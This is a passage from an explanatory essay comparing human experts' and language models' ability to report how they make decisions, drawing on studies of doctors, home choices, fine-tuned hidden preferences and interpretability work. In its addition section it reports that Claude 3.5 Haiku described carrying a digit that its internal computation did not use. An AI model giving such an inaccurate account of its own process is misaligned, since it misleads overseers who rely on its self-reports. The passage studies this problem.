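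Newell and Shanks list several other problems. People may answer a question about importance by saying what matters in the market rather than what influenced them. They usually give their weights only once, after dozens or hundreds of judgements. Researchers also tend to invent cases in which the factors vary independently, to make the regression easier, although real factors are often correlated. A doctor who treats excess weight and high blood pressure as interchangeable warning signs may check one for some patients and the other for the rest. The regression would give each a moderate weight, while the doctor would truthfully call both very important.

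Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty asked an easier question in two studies, the second of which is *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (1992). They showed students several sets of fitted weights and asked them to pick out their own. The students did so well that the researchers wrote of an "astonishing degree of insight", although by the usual measure the same students had only poor to moderate self-knowledge.

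Some participants could more easily recognize the weights they had stated because they remembered particular numbers. In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, Harries and colleagues (2000) made this less likely by waiting ten months. They first asked 32 British family doctors whether they would prescribe certain drugs to 130 imaginary patients, each described by 13 factors. Later, each doctor saw 12 bar charts of fitted weights, one of which was their own, and chose the three that seemed closest to how they decided. The doctors included their own chart 48% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. When the charts showed stated weights instead, they included their own 50% of the time.

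So the doctors had some ability to recognise their own method, though more than half missed it even with three choices. Recognition may also require little detailed knowledge. A doctor who knows that cholesterol dominated their decisions could look for the chart with a tall bar for cholesterol and ignore the other 12 factors.

For someone building an expert system, the ability to recognise weights is useful only if a statistician has already calculated them. Reilly and Doherty also used both sets of weights to predict judgements they had held back, and the fitted weights did better for almost every participant. But experts' own accounts are sometimes the better predictor. Ikomi and Guion (2000) used structured interviews to draw out how 19 flight instructors made their judgements, and for 12 of them these accounts predicted the judgements better than fitted weights did. As with the surgeons,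 the kind of question seems to have made a large difference.

### Choosing a home

More recent work suggests that ordinary people know surprisingly well how much weight they gave each attribute, at least in choices they have just made. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films. The options differed in nine attributes, such as a home's size or the quality of a film's plot. They then reported how much each attribute had counted and whether they had used any of three common shortcuts, such as looking only at the most important attribute.

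The researchers fitted a model to each person's choices that allowed for these shortcuts. Only 40% of participants had weighed all the attributes in the way earlier studies assumed everyone did. With this model, the average correlation between stated and fitted weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. About half the people choosing homes had used a single attribute, which is easy to report. When people who used a single attribute were excluded, the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. When the researchers described the homes task to 147 decision scientists, they predicted a correlation of 0.44 on average.

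People were less accurate in describing how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported which shortcuts they had used, compared with the 17% expected from guessing.

The findings about experts still stand despite these results. Morris and colleagues told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose, and asked them about it soon afterwards. The participants were also expressing their own tastes, and had not spent ten years practising the task, as a surgeon or a chess master has. But the results do show how much an unsuitable model can understate people's self-knowledge.

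### An observer's guess

A self-report can be accurate without coming from self-knowledge. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people usually explain their behaviour using common theories of cause and effect. If an outsider's guess is just as accurate as the person's own explanation, there is no reason to think the person has special access to the cause.

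In one of their experiments, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the one on the far right. They said they chose it for its quality and denied that position had mattered. Critics replied that the shoppers may have been right. If they examined the stockings from left to right and preferred each new pair as long as it seemed no worse than the one before, they would have ended up with the rightmost pair while judging only quality.

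Morris and colleagues applied the outside-observer test to their own results. They showed each observer all the choices one participant had made and paid the observer according to how well they identified that participant's weights. Although the participants were not paid for accuracy, their average correlation was higher than the observers' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. The participants evidently knew something that observers did not infer from the choices and common sense.

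### Language models with hidden weights

A language model has read far more about how people choose homes than any observer has, so it can easily give a plausible explanation of a choice. To deal with this, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini preferences that common sense could not predict.

The researchers invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth chose between flats, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed in five attributes, and the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. They then fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on 50 choices by each character. These examples showed which option the character chose but never mentioned the weights.

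The researchers next had the models make 50 new choices for each character and used regression to estimate the weights behind them. The estimated weights correlated with the random weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for the smaller model, so the training had worked. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The models could not see any of their earlier choices, so they could not infer the weights from them.

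The table gives the correlation between the weights the models reported and the weights recovered from their choices.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses by the original models, without the hidden preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Hidden preferences, before training in self-report | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Hidden preferences, after training in self-report | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Models' own preferences, before training in self-report | 0.46 | 0.40 |
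| Models' own preferences, after training in self-report | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The original models' guesses were almost worthless, so the fine-tuned models' reports must have drawn on something they had learned from the examples.

Plunkett and colleagues trained the models in self-report by giving them the correct weights for 50 of the characters. They tested the models on the other 50, then swapped the two groups. The researchers drew each character's weights separately, so the models could not work out Thor's weights from Macbeth's. The training must therefore have helped the models report information they already had, much as structured questions helped surgeons recall steps they had left out.

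The last two rows show whether the training carried over to preferences the researchers had not instilled. The models made choices on behalf of 100 new characters, such as choosing a cereal for Jean Valjean. The improvement was at least as large as before. But this is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because common sense about what Jean Valjean would like could guide both the choice and the report. The training may also have taught the models how to use the scale from −100 to 100.

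The correlations do not show how precise the reports are. If weights are spread evenly between −100 and 100, someone who knew only whether each attribute counted for or against an option, and always reported 100 or −100, would score about 0.87. The models scored less than that, so their reports may have been only roughly accurate about the size of each weight. Plunkett and colleagues compare the trained models with the best human results, which were about 0.80. However, the people in those studies were reporting their own preferences, often for a single attribute, and the researchers calculated a separate correlation for each person.

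### How a model adds 36 and 59

The result for addition is less encouraging. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in 2024. They trained a second network to imitate the model's internal activity using features that people could interpret more easily. For a given question, they traced which features influenced one another and the answer.

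When the model added 36 and 59, they found two sets of features working in parallel:

- One estimated the size of the answer. Features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activated a feature for sums near 92.
- The other found the last digit exactly. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated a feature for sums ending in 5. The model had in effect memorised this entry in the addition table.

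Many numbers end in 5, but 95 is the closest of them to 92. Together, the two results give the right answer.

The researchers then asked the model how it got 95. It replied that it added 6 and 9 to get 15, "carried the 1", and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. This is the method children learn at school. The researchers traced the features again for the version of the question used in this conversation and found the same two paths.

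The model's account was partly right, since the model did combine the 6 and the 9. But the account left out the estimate and described a carrying step that the researchers found no sign of. This is a clear case of stating a rule without using it. Nobody could have detected the mistake in the account from the answer, because both methods give 95.

Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while its method of adding developed because it produced correct answers. The experts the Dreyfus brothers described recited rules they had followed at an earlier stage of learning, but there is no reason to think that the model ever added by carrying.

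The evidence for the two paths is good but incomplete. In one check, the model had to supply the year in a reference to volume 36 of a journal. The year before the journal began was 1959, so finding the last two digits again meant adding 36 and 59, and the model predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced the features for 6 plus 9 with those for 9 plus 9, it predicted 1998. This shows that the features affect the last digit, as the explanation requires. But the second network imitates the model imperfectly, and the method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the questions they tried.

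Studies of other models also found methods of addition unlike the one taught in school. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three medium-sized language models represent numbers along a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. They proposed that the models add with a version of the Clock method from modular addition. In May 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire reported in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* that Llama 3.1 8B has a general-purpose addition module that works with numbers arranged in circles. The model also uses this module to work out which month comes six months after August. Researchers have revised the Clock account of small networks, so some details of these explanations may change too.

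The addition result does not contradict the experiment with hidden weights, because reporting a weight is different from reporting a procedure. A weight describes how much an attribute affects the choice, not the steps the network takes to reach it, and many different computations could produce the same weights. Someone can know that price matters most to them without knowing how their brain compares two prices. Plunkett and colleagues therefore showed that models can report some facts about how they decide, but did not show that models can report the procedure.

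The two tasks also differ in how easily a model can find a ready-made answer, because schoolbooks explain how to add 36 and 59 but no book explains why Macbeth prefers low ceilings. A model may be most likely to misdescribe its method on tasks where people have often written down their own.

### Training models to explain themselves

If models learn to explain by imitating people, researchers could train them on correct explanations of their own computations instead. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, using interpretability tools to supply the correct explanations. They fine-tuned models to describe in ordinary language what information a feature carries, how parts of the model's internal activity affect one another, and which words in a question influence the answer.

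After training on tens of thousands of examples, the models could to some extent explain cases outside their training. A model trained to explain its own computations generally did better than another model trained to explain them, even when the other model was much more capable. If the explanations had depended only on general knowledge of how language models work, the more capable model should have had the advantage. The researchers conclude that part of the improvement comes from a model's privileged access to its own internal activity.

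This approach is promising because a trained model could answer many questions that would take researchers a long time to investigate. But its explanations can be no more trustworthy than the tools that supplied the examples. If those tools miss a computation, the model will learn to leave it out. The tasks are also much narrower than describing a whole procedure. A model could correctly report that the 6 and the 9 influenced the last digit of 95 and still wrongly report that it carried the 1.

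### Telling self-knowledge from a good guess

A report can be accurate without drawing on the process it describes. A model that adds by carrying could describe its method correctly by copying the description from a schoolbook. Hidden random weights rule out this kind of copying, but an accurate report could still come from something other than the process.

Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that their models may not have introspected. Fine-tuning on Macbeth's choices could have taught the models two separate things, to choose low ceilings and to say that low ceilings matter. An earlier study by Betley and colleagues (2025) has the same difficulty. They fine-tuned models to take risks, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking, although no training example had described them that way.

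One way to test whether GPT-4o's reports depend on special access is to compare them with an observer's, as Nisbett and Wilson proposed. A researcher could show a different model the 50 choices from which GPT-4o learned Macbeth's preferences and ask it to estimate the weights. If it did as well as GPT-4o, special access would not be needed to explain the accuracy of GPT-4o's reports. Binder and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison and found that models trained to predict their own answers did so better than other models could. But a model can predict a feature of its answer by working out the answer and then reporting that feature, without any information about how it reached the answer. The observer test is therefore more informative when the question is about how the model reached its answer.

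A more direct test would be to change the decision process and check whether the report changes too. After fine-tuning, researchers could find the internal activity that makes Macbeth avoid high ceilings and weaken it. They would then ask the model for Macbeth's weights in a new conversation, where it could not see any choices. If the reported weight for ceiling height fell by about the right amount, the report would probably depend on the same activity as the choice. If the reported weight stayed the same, the model would be repeating a description it had stored separately.

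To test a model's account of how it adds, researchers would have to change its method without changing its answer. Replacing the features for 6 plus 9 changed the year from 1995 to 1998, and a model could respond to a strange answer by making up a reason for it. Researchers could instead train two copies of a model to add by different methods, without giving either copy a description of its method, and examine their internal computations to confirm that the training had worked. Both copies would answer 95, and both would have been trained on the same schoolbooks. If each copy then described its own method correctly for many sums, the difference between their descriptions would almost certainly come from the difference in how they add.
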